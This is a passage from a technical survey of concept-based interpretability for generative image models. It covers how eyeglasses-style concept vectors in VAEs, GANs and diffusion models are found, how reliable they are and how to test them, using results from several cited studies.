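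Wu and colleagues' experiment with open mouths shows that the choice of test labels can strongly affect a result. Four networks trained on the original labels were about 94% accurate on test photographs with original labels, but only 85% to 86% accurate when the test labels were corrected. They had learned peculiarities of the original labels, which raised their accuracy on the original test. Networks trained on corrected labels reached 95% on the corrected test, but only 85% to 86% on the original one. Faulty test labels can therefore make a classifier look worse even when it is closer to the intended concept.

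A test on different photographs isn't always independent. Terhörst and colleagues trained classifiers on labels from CelebA and another face dataset, then used the classifiers to label 3.3 million photographs from a third. Most of the new labels for "eyeglasses" and "attractive" come from the CelebA classifier, so anyone who uses them to check a CelebA concept vector is still relying partly on CelebA's labels.

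They also discarded predictions a classifier was uncertain about. Their evaluators agreed with all 100 of the new "attractive" labels they checked, compared with 81 of 100 in CelebA. Leaving out borderline faces can raise agreement this much without making the concept less subjective. For eyeglasses, agreement fell from 96% to 90%, and a fifth of the positive labels were wrong.

A better check would use equal numbers of men and women both with and without glasses, so that masculine features could not predict the label. People could also count how many faces in a sample of edited images have glasses. People describing latent traversals can also report changes that have no label, such as brighter lighting. Their descriptions can establish that a change is visible and has a name, at least for the faces shown, but not how the encoder uses the variable for real photographs.

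### Conditions for recovering the true concepts

Another approach is to prove that a method would find the true concepts if the data had certain properties. In these proofs, the "true concepts" are the factors that generated the images. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, study the recovery of such factors from a finished encoder, without any labels. They assume that the encoder's output e is a linear mixture of the factors z,

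e = Dz

where the matrix D loses no information and e has exactly as many components as there are factors. The factors are identifiable if a method is guaranteed to find directions that undo the mixture, apart from the factors' order and scale. Leemann and colleagues compare four methods:

| Method | Condition on the factors | Condition on the images or encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Uncorrelated, with unequal variances | The encoder represents the factors at right angles |
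| Independent component analysis (ICA) | Independent, with at most one Gaussian | Any mixture that can be undone |
| Disjoint mechanism analysis (DMA) | None | Each factor changes different pixels |
| Independent mechanism analysis (IMA) | None | The factors' effects on the pixels are at right angles, and their relative strengths vary between images |

ICA allows only one Gaussian factor because it can fail to detect a rotation of several Gaussian factors, as in the example of glasses and age. DMA and IMA avoid this problem by using the pixels. They also require the encoder to ignore pixel changes that the factors could not have caused.

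A picture with two pixels shows how DMA works. Suppose glasses g change only pixel A and a smile s changes only pixel B, so that A = g and B = s. The encoder outputs two mixtures:

e₁ = g + s
e₂ = g − s

Both outputs depend on both pixels, with gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) with respect to A and B. DMA searches for combinations of e₁ and e₂ that depend on different pixels. The only such pair, apart from scale and order, is e₁ + e₂ = 2g and e₁ − e₂ = 2s, which separates glasses from smiling. This works even if people with glasses smile more often than others.

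IMA only requires the gradients to be at right angles. In this example, the mixtures meet that requirement, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0, so IMA can't rule them out in favor of the true factors. If glasses have twice as much effect in another picture, so that A = 2g, the gradients of the mixtures become (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Their dot product is 0.25 − 1 = −0.75, which rules the mixtures out. IMA therefore works only if the relative strengths vary between pictures.

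Leemann and colleagues tested the methods on four kinds of VAE trained on 3D Shapes, after resampling the images so that two factors were correlated. DMA gave the best DCI score in 11 of 12 comparisons, and its largest improvement was from 0.50 to 0.64. In the remaining comparison, it lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.56. PCA scored worse than the original axes for every model. The images meet DMA's condition only roughly, and DMA's scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.75. Leemann and colleagues note that a perfect score is usually impossible because the models do not encode every factor linearly.

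### Labels that don't name the concepts

*Provable concept learning for interpretable predictions using variational autoencoders* (Taeb, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2022) uses class labels to find unlabelled concepts. Its model, CLAP (Concept Learning and Prediction), combines a VAE with a simple classifier. In one application, the labels are diseases on chest X-rays and the concepts might include the shape of the heart or lungs.

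CLAP assumes that the images come from "core" factors, which depend on the labels, and "style" factors, such as scanner properties, which do not. Among images with the same labels, the core factors must be independent and Gaussian. Their distributions must differ enough between groups with different labels, and no two settings of the factors may produce the same image.

The differences between groups make it possible to detect such a rotation. If one rotates two independent factors z₁ and z₂ by 45 degrees, as in the earlier example, the covariance of the rotated variables is

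(variance of z₂ − variance of z₁) ÷ 2

In a group where both factors have variance 1, the rotated variables have zero covariance and fit as well as the original ones. In a group where z₁ has variance 4 and z₂ has variance 1, the rotated variables have covariance −1.5, which violates the model's assumption that the variables are independent in every group.

Taeb and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect training, CLAP recovers the core factors apart from their order and scale. The main result applies to images without noise. The model needs at least as many latent variables as true factors, and a penalty removes unnecessary ones. If a simple classifier can make the best possible predictions from the true factors, CLAP's predictions are also optimal.

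The tests of CLAP on 3D Shapes, MPI3D and SmallNORB used artificial labels based on a few chosen factors, such as the shape, size and colour of an object. Each latent traversal appeared to show one chosen factor, but this was judged by eye. The classifier was more than 99% accurate. Recovery of the factors was worse when only one label was available. For the chest X-rays, the true factors were unknown. People looked at the traversals and named two of the variables "heart shape" and "lung shape". These names are plausible, but nothing in the data can confirm them.

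A narrower guarantee concerns whether a concept matters for a prediction. Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, give each concept an artificial copy that is correlated with the other concepts in the same way but adds no information about the class. They keep a concept only if it is sufficiently more useful for the prediction than its copy. The user sets a limit, such as 10%, on the average share of unimportant concepts among those selected. The method does not check the names, so if a variable called "eyeglasses" really represents masculine features, it may correctly find the variable important and leave the wrong name in place.

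### When does a human name fit?

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* treats naming as a comparison between two sets of concepts for the same images, a person's and a machine's. The name "glasses" fits one of the machine's variables if increasing the person's glasses concept always moves the variable in the same direction, and changing the person's other concepts doesn't move it while the glasses concept stays fixed. These are the alignment conditions from *GlanceNets*, applied to the person's concepts.

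A photographer could run this test by taking pictures of the same people with and without glasses under the same lighting, then varying their expression or hairstyle. The results would be closer to ground truth for the encoder than any set of ordinary labels. They would not be ground truth for the decoder, because that would require changing the model's variables and observing which concepts change in the output.

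Two concepts can be correlated and still pass. Even if most people with glasses in a dataset are men, one can put glasses on a woman. If one concept causes another, a correct representation should reflect this. Heating metal changes its colour, so the colour variable should respond when someone changes the temperature variable, unless the colour is held fixed. Several variables can also share a name if the person can understand how they work together. For example, two variables might together describe an object's position.

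A variable with leakage fails this test even if it matches every label. For example, an eyeglasses variable that also encodes age changes when the age setting changes.

Alignment also depends on the person. A doctor may understand "intraepithelial" when a patient does not, and two people who disagree about which faces are attractive would need different variables. User studies are needed to find out how simple a relationship must be for a person to follow it, because this can't be derived mathematically.

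### Do photographs of faces meet the assumptions?

Ordinary face photographs violate most of the conditions for provable recovery. Many facial attributes are correlated, so the guarantees for PCA and ICA do not apply. CLAP allows correlations that its labels explain, but if the only label were "eyeglasses", age and grey hair would still be correlated among people with glasses and among people without them. DMA's condition fails because glasses and eye shape affect some of the same pixels, and ageing changes most of the face.

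Some photographs also hide the factors. Dark sunglasses can hide whether a person's eyes are brown or blue, so different factors can produce the same image, which CLAP does not allow. Wu and colleagues found 797 images in CelebA that don't show whether the mouth is open, for example because a microphone covers it. They did not examine every image by hand, so there may be more.

Leemann and colleagues' theory also requires as many factors as latent dimensions. For Brocki and Chung's VAE, that would mean exactly 400 factors, all encoded linearly, and nobody has a list of 400 factors that generate a face.

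A method can still work when its assumptions are not met, as DMA's improvements on 3D Shapes show. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that most practical data do not strictly satisfy their conditions and that the quality of the results depends on how badly the data violate them. This effect is hard to measure on faces because the true factors are unknown. Leemann and colleagues faced the same problem when they applied DMA to a classifier of bird photographs. One of the directions DMA found ran from black birds to white ones, and they checked this interpretation by comparing the direction with the human label "primary color: white".

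## How do concept explanations fare when they are tested?

Even without ground truth, researchers can check whether a second sample of photographs gives the same eyeglasses vector as the first. If it doesn't, the vector partly depends on which photographs were sampled. Most tests of this kind used classifiers, so a user of a VAE has to work out which results apply to their model.

### How many photographs a vector needs

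Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much concept vectors vary when the random non-examples change. They drew between 10 and 300 non-examples, computed 50 vectors for each sample size, and added up the variances of the vectors' components. They tested image classifiers, language models, a small network for tabular data and models that combine images with text, but no VAE. In every case the variance fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of non-examples.

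For a difference of means, this follows from elementary statistics, so it also holds for a VAE. With n photographs of people with glasses and N of people without, the total variance of the vector is

T₁/n + T₂/N

where T₁ and T₂ are the summed variances of the latent variables within each group. Increasing N alone never removes the first term. This matters because concept collections are often small. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled images, has about 50 examples.

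Suppose a VAE has 400 latent variables, each with variance 1 in both groups, and the true difference between the group means has length 2. If the concept vector is the difference between the means of two samples of 50 photographs, its noise has a squared length of about 400/50 + 400/50 = 16, compared with 4 for the true difference. Two vectors from separate samples share only the true difference, so their cosine similarity is about 4 ÷ (4 + 16) = 0.2. With 2,000 photographs per group, the squared length of the noise falls to 0.4 and the similarity rises to 0.91. Brocki and Chung averaged over 2,000 images per attribute, which would be enough in this example.

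The variance of TCAV scores, by contrast, often stopped falling as N grew, because the score counts only whether a concept raises or lowers the output, not by how much. Suppose a concept clearly raises the output for 50 of 100 inputs, clearly lowers it for 30, and has almost no effect on the other 20. A tiny change in the concept vector can flip the sign of the effect for all 20 at once, so the score may be 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. Averaging over several independent runs solves this.

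Wenkmann and Garreau therefore advise users who need the vector, for instance to edit images, to compute one difference of means from as many random examples as is practical. They advise users who need a TCAV score to split the examples among several runs. Neither procedure removes the effect of correlated attributes.

### Vectors from two datasets

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, switched to a different dataset instead of drawing a new sample from the same one. Their model classified photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each of 32 concepts, they computed one vector from ADE20k and another from Pascal, two collections of labelled photographs. The table shows five of the concepts. The detection score (AUC) is the chance, in percent, that a vector ranks a random image with the concept above a random image without it.

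| Concept | Cosine similarity of the vectors | Detection score, ADE20k | Detection score, Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | −0.024 | 92.6 | 82.8 |
| Bag | 0.006 | 79.4 | 75.4 |
| Pole | 0.059 | 89.0 | 79.3 |
| Box | 0.086 | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| Ceiling | 0.267 | 96.6 | 93.0 |
| Mean of all 32 | 0.087 | 92.0 | 88.1 |

Both vectors for "rock" detect rocks well, yet they are almost at right angles. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets caused this. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pahde and colleagues showed that a linear classifier also subtracts unrelated signals that interfere with detection, and these signals may differ between datasets. Sampling noise may also explain some of the difference between the vectors, since single vectors from the same collection of chest X-rays had an average similarity of only 0.27.

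Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing examples that resemble the model's training data. Computing a concept vector from CelebA images for a VAE trained on CelebA follows this advice, but the vector may not work on faces from another source.

They also found that concepts are often harder to detect than the classes they are meant to explain. On a precision scale from 0 to 100, the class "bathroom" scored 43.3, while the concepts "toilet" and "shower" scored 39.9 and 18.8. They argue that a classifier is unlikely to recognise bathrooms by first recognising something harder. Several weak clues might still add up to a strong one, since a bathroom with a hidden toilet may show a sink. The comparison doesn't apply directly to a VAE, which has no classes, but a concept that no detector can find in its latent space is a poor candidate for explaining the VAE.

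### Red triangles

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces Elements, a synthetic dataset for studying when concept vectors mislead. Each image contains several objects, each with a colour, a shape and a texture. Researchers choose which combinations may occur and which concepts define a class, so an accurate classifier has to use those concepts.

Researchers trained classifiers on three versions of a dataset of colored shapes. In the first, every combination was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red. In the third, red and triangle always occurred together. The cosine similarity between the vectors for "red" and "triangle" rose with each version, and in the third it was nearly as high as the similarity between two vectors for the same concept.

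This entanglement produced a false explanation. Colour is irrelevant to the class "striped triangles", but TCAV gave "red" a high score when triangles were the only red shape. The classifier had correctly labelled all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on red. More likely, the vector for "red" also encoded "triangle".

Correlated attributes can do the same to the concept vectors of a VAE. Nicolson and colleagues also found that vectors for mutually exclusive concepts tended to point in opposite directions, so their vector for "red" also meant "not blue" and "not green". In a face VAE, a vector for blond hair would probably subtract black hair as well. This is useful for editing, but the name "blond" then describes only part of what the vector does.

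### Layers and locations

A classifier has many layers, and each can give a different vector for the same concept. Let f be the computation that turns the activations a of one layer into those of a later layer. Two vectors v₁ and v₂ have the same effect on the network if

f(a + v₁) = f(a) + v₂

for every input. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this requires f to be linear apart from a part that repeats exactly with period v₁, which is unlikely in a real network. A single ReLU shows the difficulty. Adding 1 to an activation of 2 raises the ReLU's output by 1, but adding 1 to an activation of −2 leaves the output at 0, so no single v₂ fits both cases.

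TCAV scores from different layers can therefore contradict each other. In one of the Elements classifiers, the concept "cross" appeared to raise the score for the class "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next, although both layers encoded shapes well. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 means all layers agree on the direction of the effect and 0 means they split evenly. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a classifier of ordinary photographs. But 23% of the cases for Elements and 14% for the photograph classifier scored 0.5 or less, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

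An eyeglasses vector normally belongs to the VAE's latent space, so the user doesn't have to choose a layer. The result still applies to the decoder, where adding the same vector to two faces changes the later layers differently. This is desirable for editing, because the glasses have to fit each face.

A concept vector can also include a location. Nicolson and colleagues used examples with stripes only on the left to obtain a vector for "stripes on the left". They used such vectors to show that a classifier treated the two sides of an image differently. In CelebA, glasses are nearly always near the middle of the picture, so a glasses vector may stand for "glasses in the middle". One could test this by shifting some photographs sideways and checking whether the glasses score falls.

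In a test on skin lesions, concept vectors were more accurate for non-medical features than for medical ones. Nicolson and colleagues trained a classifier to detect melanoma and computed vectors from 70 images per concept. Vectors for medical features, such as irregular streaks, were only 50% to 65% accurate when the non-examples were random images, and guessing would give 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the non-examples were images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature. Vectors for rulers, dark corners and dark borders reached 80% to 90%, probably because these features are simpler. Glasses are more like a ruler than like irregular streaks, so the medical results may be too pessimistic a guide to how well a vector for glasses would work. Nicolson and colleagues conclude only that people who use concept vectors should check for these problems.

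### Maps from a network with random weights

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the pixels, and recomputed the maps along the way.

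Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the model's weights were randomized. Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed, even when every weight was random. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input still showed a bird's outline after many layers were randomized, but the positive and negative values in their maps no longer matched the original. A map may therefore look convincing because of the photograph rather than what the model learned.

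Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. The plain gradient maps differed a lot from those of a network trained on the correct labels. The Guided Backpropagation maps also changed visibly, but they still highlighted plausible parts of the image.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, defend Guided Backpropagation by arguing that the choice of images can decide the outcome. When a handwritten digit is the only thing in an image, a random network and a trained one may both highlight the digit, and both maps may be right. Yona and Greenfeld therefore removed the bottom half of some digits and trained a classifier to detect the removal. The Guided Backpropagation maps differed clearly from those of a random network.

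In another of their experiments, each image combined two photographs, only one of which determined the label. The trained network's maps focused on the relevant photograph, while a random network's maps highlighted both.

Yona and Greenfeld present only example maps, but these show that Guided Backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. They don't show that the method will do so for eyeglasses. If a map of glasses stays the same after all the trained weights are randomized, it may still highlight the right pixels, but it provides no evidence about what the encoder learned.

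### The same checks on a VAE's encoder

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extended both checks from ordinary classifiers to networks that locate objects in images. The checks are also relevant to concept saliency maps, because Brocki and Chung used Guided Backpropagation to make some of their maps.

For a VAE, one would replace the encoder's weights with random ones, starting with the layers that compute the latent means. The main complication is that the concept vector was computed in the old latent space. Keeping that vector tests whether the gradient calculation depends on the weights. Computing a new one from the same labelled photographs tests the whole method, but then even an untrained encoder can give a sensible map.

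A linear encoder shows why. Let it compute z = Wx, where x is the photograph and W is a matrix of independent random weights with mean 0 and equal variance. If d is the average photograph with glasses minus the average photograph without, the new concept vector is Wd. The concept score is then (Wd) · (Wx), and its gradient with respect to the pixels is

WᵀWd

Averaged over many random encoders, this is proportional to d. The map would probably highlight the area around the eyes, even though none of these encoders has learned anything. A single random encoder would give a noisier map. A real encoder isn't linear, but one should still compare its map with d, which can be computed without a model.

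Testing the maps with shuffled labels takes much less computation for a VAE than for a classifier. The VAE never trained on the labels, so one can shuffle "glasses" and "no glasses", compute a new vector and make new maps without retraining. If the new maps look like the originals, the glasses labels had little influence on the originals. Visual comparison can mislead, so one should also compute the correlation between old and new maps over many photographs, using both signed and absolute values.

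### When disentangled variables share pixels

Crabbé and van der Schaar used saliency maps to test the common belief that each latent variable in a disentangled VAE responds to a different part of the image. They trained β-VAEs and β-TCVAEs on handwritten digits and dSprites and made a map for each latent variable. The maps for several variables often highlighted the same part of an image, and the part highlighted for one variable could change between similar images. Increasing β did not reliably make the maps of different variables more distinct.

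These results are evidence against inferring a variable's meaning from its map. They are weaker evidence against disentanglement itself, because variables with different, accurate names can depend on the same pixels. A variable is harder to name if its map highlights different regions in similar images, regardless of its disentanglement score.

### Tables instead of pictures

Companies and hospitals also use VAEs to fill in missing values in tables or to detect unusual records. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, tested whether measures developed for image VAEs also work on tables. They trained five kinds of VAE on each of four tables and on dSprites, using three random seeds each time, which gave 75 models in total.

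Roy and colleagues had to change some measures first. DCI assumes that the data come from known, independent factors. A table of personal incomes doesn't come with a list of such factors, so they grouped its columns under names such as "education" and "employment". They also changed how they measured each latent variable's effect on the output. Their earlier study moved every variable between −3 and 3, but if a variable has a standard deviation of only 0.1, moving it to 3 takes it 30 standard deviations from its mean. For a roughly linear decoder, this makes the effect look ten times too large, so the new version scales the steps to each variable's own spread.

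The β-VAE, with β = 4, lost much more of its effect on tables than on dSprites:

| Data | Average effect, standard VAE | Average effect, β-VAE | β-VAE's reconstruction error relative to standard VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.078 | 0.0003 | 1.99 |
| Credit default | 0.160 | 0.087 | 2.13 |
| Bank marketing | 0.130 | 0.029 | 2.66 |
| Wine quality | 0.173 | 0.056 | 2.40 |
| dSprites | 0.168 | 0.133 | 1.06 |

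On the income data, changing a latent variable of the β-VAE had almost no effect on the output. Roy and colleagues suggest that table columns are less redundant than neighbouring pixels, so a penalty that works for an image model removes essential information from a table model. They tried only one value of β, and a weaker penalty might have avoided the problem.

The β-VAE nevertheless had the best average scores on the tabular data for two measures of how well latent variables match named groups. This contradicts the paper's practical advice, which calls it the worst model for tabular data by every metric. Both measures depend only on how the encoder responds to changes in the columns, so a latent variable can appear to specialise in "education" even if the decoder barely uses it.

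The group names also explained little. One of the two measures, modularity, is 1 if each latent variable responds to a single group and 0 if it responds equally to all. It averaged 0.099 over all models, but assigning the columns to groups at random gave 0.080. Roy and colleagues treat the difference as evidence that the named groups are real, but it is small compared with the score for random groups.

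According to the paper's summary, modularity was about 50% lower on tables than on images, but the detailed averages, 0.092 and 0.125, differ by only 26%. Some of this gap may come from correlations between table columns, since the only image dataset, dSprites, has independent factors. Testing a table with independent columns, or photographs with correlated attributes, would help separate the effect of correlation from the effect of data type.

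Another measure estimates how much of an effect passes through each layer of the encoder. It failed because every signal in these encoders has to pass through every layer, so the estimate was close to 100% everywhere. The same happened on dSprites, so the problem isn't specific to tables.

### Benchmarks with known concepts

Elements tests whether an explanation identifies the concepts a classifier needs. *ConEx* (2026) adds a score for the concept vector itself. This score, the vector-concept match, is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the latent vectors of examples with the concept. *ConEx* also uses FunnyBirds, a set of rendered birds whose parts researchers can remove to see how the classifier reacts. These benchmarks are for classifiers, but one could compute the vector-concept match for a VAE.

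The result would be hard to interpret. In the earlier example with 400 latent variables, a typical latent vector has length 20, and the true glasses vector has length 2. If half the people wear glasses and the average latent vector is zero, the average dot product for wearers is 2. Dividing by 20 × 2 gives a score of only 0.05, even though the vector is correct. The score also uses only examples with the concept, so it doesn't show whether faces without glasses would score just as high. For a VAE, comparing faces with and without glasses is more informative.

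### Do people predict a model better?

Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online to use explanations of their scene classifier. Participants ticked the concepts they could see in each photograph. A formula turned the ticks into scores for four classes, and the class with the highest score became the prediction of the classifier's output. Another group saw example images for each class instead.

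| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example images | 11.6 seconds | Not applicable | 60.0% |

People given any of the four kinds of explanation did much better than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time. But the concepts had little or no advantage over example images. The results varied so much that, with about 31 people per group, a gap of 5 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

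The test favoured the concept explanations by using only photographs for which the formula gives the right answer if someone ticks every concept correctly. The errors therefore came from people failing to recognise concepts. Recognition is less of a problem for eyeglasses, about which Wu and colleagues' annotators almost always agreed. Most participants had little experience with machine learning, but Ramaswamy and colleagues doubt that this affected how well they recognised objects.

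The study does not show whether a concept vector helps people predict what a VAE will produce. In a comparable experiment, people would see a face and a description of the vector, then choose which of several pictures the decoder will produce when the vector is added. If people who know only the name "eyeglasses" choose a picture that only adds glasses, but the decoder also makes the person older, their mistakes would show that the name leaves out the change in age.

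### Checking an eyeglasses vector

Someone with a trained face VAE and labelled photographs could run these checks without retraining the model:

1. **Repeat the calculation.** Split the photographs into two separate halves and compute a vector from each. If their cosine similarity is low, use more photographs, especially of people with glasses.
2. **Test the score within groups.** On new photographs, compare women with and without glasses, then men with and without glasses. If the score separates the mixed group much better than either sex alone, the vector relies partly on sex.
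3. **Compare the vector with others.** Compute vectors for attributes such as "male" and "young". A high similarity to the glasses vector is a reason to balance the photographs and compute it again.
4. **Change the photographs.** Try sunglasses, thin frames, faces shifted to one side and faces from another dataset. The score should stay high for anything the user wants to call eyeglasses.
5. **Randomise the maps.** Make new saliency maps with shuffled labels and with a random encoder, and compare the original map with the difference between the two average photographs.
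6. **Decode the edits.** Add the vector to many bare faces in several step sizes, scaled to the normal spread of the glasses score. Have people count how often glasses appear and what else changes, and repeat the edits with a vector of the same length from shuffled labels.

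## Do the methods carry over to GANs and diffusion models?

To find an eyeglasses vector in a VAE, researchers start by encoding labelled photographs. A GAN has latent vectors but no encoder, so they either generate pictures and label them afterwards, or invert the generator by searching for a latent vector that reproduces a given photograph. Latent diffusion models have an encoder, usually as part of a VAE, but that VAE mostly compresses the picture, so researchers look for named concepts in the network that removes the noise.

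### Labelling what a GAN generates

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) used a segmentation network to mark which pixels of a generated picture show a table, a tree or another object. For each unit of the generator, they enlarged its feature map to the size of the picture and measured how well the strongly active area overlapped with each kind of object. One unit in a generator of dining rooms matched tables with an IoU of 0.34.

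A unit can match tables without producing them, so they also forced groups of units on and off:

Effect = average presence of the object with the units on − average presence with the units off

Switching off larger and larger groups of "tree" units removed more and more trees from pictures of churches while the buildings stayed. This resembles the causal concept effect, except that the intervention is inside the generator. Most of the units that matched an object were in the middle layers. In the layer next to the latent vector, almost no units did.

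Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, looked for directions in the latent space that match named attributes. They generated about 500,000 faces, scored each one for attributes such as eyeglasses and age, and trained a linear classifier for each attribute to separate the latent vectors. The eyeglasses direction is the normal to the eyeglasses classifier's boundary. It depends on the scores but, unlike a direction in a VAE, not on an approximate encoder, because each latent vector is exactly the one that produced the picture.

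The boundary was 95.6% accurate for eyeglasses on faces with clear scores and 80.1% on all the others. If few of the generated faces wore glasses, always answering "no" could have been more than 80.1% accurate. Moving along the direction added glasses in the published examples, which is better evidence than the accuracy on those other faces.

Older people are more likely to wear glasses, so the directions for glasses and age overlap. To add glasses without ageing the face, Shen and colleagues subtract the shared part:

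n = n₁ − (n₁ · n₂) n₂

Here n₁ is the direction for glasses and n₂ is the direction for age, both of length 1. If n₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and n₂ = (0, 1), the result is (0.8, 0), and moving along it leaves the age score unchanged. The face may still look older if the score is a poor measure of age.

Applying these methods to real images requires inversion, which means finding latent vectors from which the generator can reconstruct them. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained an encoder to do this for skin lesions and chest X-rays, using a StyleGAN as the generator. They predicted medical concepts from these vectors about as accurately as the best existing concept bottleneck models. They then moved vectors along a concept's direction to see which part of the image changed.

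However, they fine-tuned the generator together with the encoder, so the result describes an altered generator. Kulkarni and colleagues' concept controller avoids this by keeping the generator frozen. Inversion can also lose details of the original picture, such as a pair of rimless glasses, and no concept vector can explain a detail that has been lost.

### Tokens instead of latent variables

A vector-quantised generator builds a picture from a codebook, as a VQ-VAE does. *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) focuses on a version in which a transformer receives a class such as "goldfinch" and chooses a codebook entry, or token, for each cell of a 16 by 16 grid. The decoder then turns the 256 tokens into a picture. A token can't move slightly towards "glasses", because the codebook may have no entry there.

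CORTEX starts by training a classifier to recognise the concept from the tokens. The generator makes the training pictures, and each is labelled with the class the generator was given. With 1,000 classes, the best version of the classifier picked the right one 53% of the time and had it among its top five guesses 78% of the time.

CORTEX then uses this classifier in two procedures. The sample-level procedure finds important tokens in pictures that the generator has already made:

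1. Add a little random noise to the token vectors and compute the gradient of the classifier's output for the concept. Repeat this and average the gradients.
2. For each token, take the largest absolute value in its part of the averaged gradient. This is its importance score.
3. Keep the 20 most important tokens in each picture. Across all pictures of the concept, keep the 100 tokens that appear most often in these lists.

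The codebook-level procedure searches the whole codebook for a combination of tokens that raises the classifier's output for the concept, without starting from an existing picture. Choosing a token is all-or-nothing and has no gradient, so the search uses a smooth approximation. It can also change only part of the grid. When Yang and colleagues changed only the tokens for a bird's head, the beak and colours gradually became those of another species. This is the kind of test that Roy and colleagues recommended for discrete latents. But the evidence consists of example pictures, and such a search can also find tokens that raise the classifier's output without resembling the concept.

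Yang and colleagues tested the sample-level procedure by covering the patches of a picture that belonged to the chosen tokens, then having four independent classifiers identify the picture's class. For comparison, they covered the patches belonging to the tokens most frequent in pictures of that class. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Classifier | Accuracy before | Loss with CORTEX, about 42 patches covered | Loss with frequent tokens, about 64 patches covered |
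|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 55.6% | 45.4 | 42.2 |
| ResNet50 | 56.1% | 46.6 | 41.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 59.0% | 9.5 | 7.3 |
| ViT-B/32 | 58.0% | 36.0 | 33.2 |

CORTEX reduced recognition more while changing fewer patches, so its tokens are in places where the class is visible. The size of the drop depends heavily on the classifier, though, and ViT-B/16 still recognised most of the pictures it had recognised before. The test also alters the finished picture, not the generator. Replacing the tokens before decoding would test more directly how the generator uses them.

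In another experiment, Yang and colleagues looked for bias in DALL-E mini, a small text-to-image model. They found ten tokens typical of "a white doctor in the hospital" and ten typical of "a black doctor in the hospital", then generated 2,000 pictures of "a doctor in the hospital". The "white" tokens appeared 8.55 times per picture and the "black" ones 2.32 times. When they considered only the five most important tokens in each training picture instead of 20, the figures were 4.80 and 2.35, so the ratio fell from nearly four to about two. The direction of the bias is clear and matches the pictures, which consistently showed white men. But because a token can also appear in a wall or a coat, the ratio doesn't measure how many white doctors there were for each black one.

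### The VAE inside a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns by removing noise. During training, one mixes a picture x₀ with random noise ε:

xₜ = √αₜ x₀ + √(1 − αₜ) ε

The number αₜ is near 1 for a slightly noisy picture and near 0 for almost pure noise. A network receives xₜ, often with a text prompt, and learns to predict the noise ε. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise, usually over many steps.

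In a latent diffusion model, x₀ is a compressed version of the picture. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) describes an autoencoder that shrinks the height and width by a fixed factor. With a factor of 8, a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells. This compression is mild enough to allow very good reconstructions. According to the survey *Efficient Diffusion Models for Vision* (2022), the autoencoder removes redundancy between pixels, and the diffusion process generates the content.

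One could still compute an eyeglasses vector in this grid. But each cell mostly describes a small patch, so the vector would probably resemble the difference between the average photograph with glasses and the average one without. Adding it to a face near the edge of the picture would put something like glasses in the middle of the picture. Brocki and Chung's VAE can do better because it compresses the whole face into 400 numbers that aren't tied to particular places in the image.

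The division of labour is a design choice, and some newer autoencoders weaken it. *Latent Diffusion Models with Masked AutoEncoders* (2025) trains the autoencoder to fill in hidden parts of a picture. Grouping its latent features into two clusters separates whole objects, while four clusters separate finer patterns in animal fur. Concept vectors might work better in such a latent space, although the clusters themselves are not named concepts.

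### A sparse autoencoder as the instrument

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, looked for concepts in the denoising network of SDXL Turbo, a text-to-image model that can generate a picture in a single step. Eleven of the network's blocks bring in information from the prompt, and each adds an update to the network's internal representation at every position of a grid. The researchers recorded these updates for 1.5 million prompts and trained a separate sparse autoencoder for each of the four blocks that affected the pictures most.

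A sparse autoencoder approximates an update h as a sum of a few learned directions:

h ≈ b + s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + s₅₁₂₀f₅₁₂₀

Here b is a constant vector, the vectors f are the features, and the coefficients s give each feature's strength at that position. The encoder keeps only the largest coefficients (10 or 160 in the main versions) and sets the others to zero. Ideally, a few features are then enough to describe each position, such as one for glasses and one for shadow.

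Although this is an autoencoder, it is not the model that the researchers want to explain. It reads the activations of SDXL Turbo and generates no pictures of its own. It has four times as many features as an update has components, whereas a VAE compresses its input. If it reconstructs an update badly, the features may miss something that SDXL Turbo uses. For this reason, the researchers changed pictures by adding a feature directly to the original update:

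h′ = h + a f
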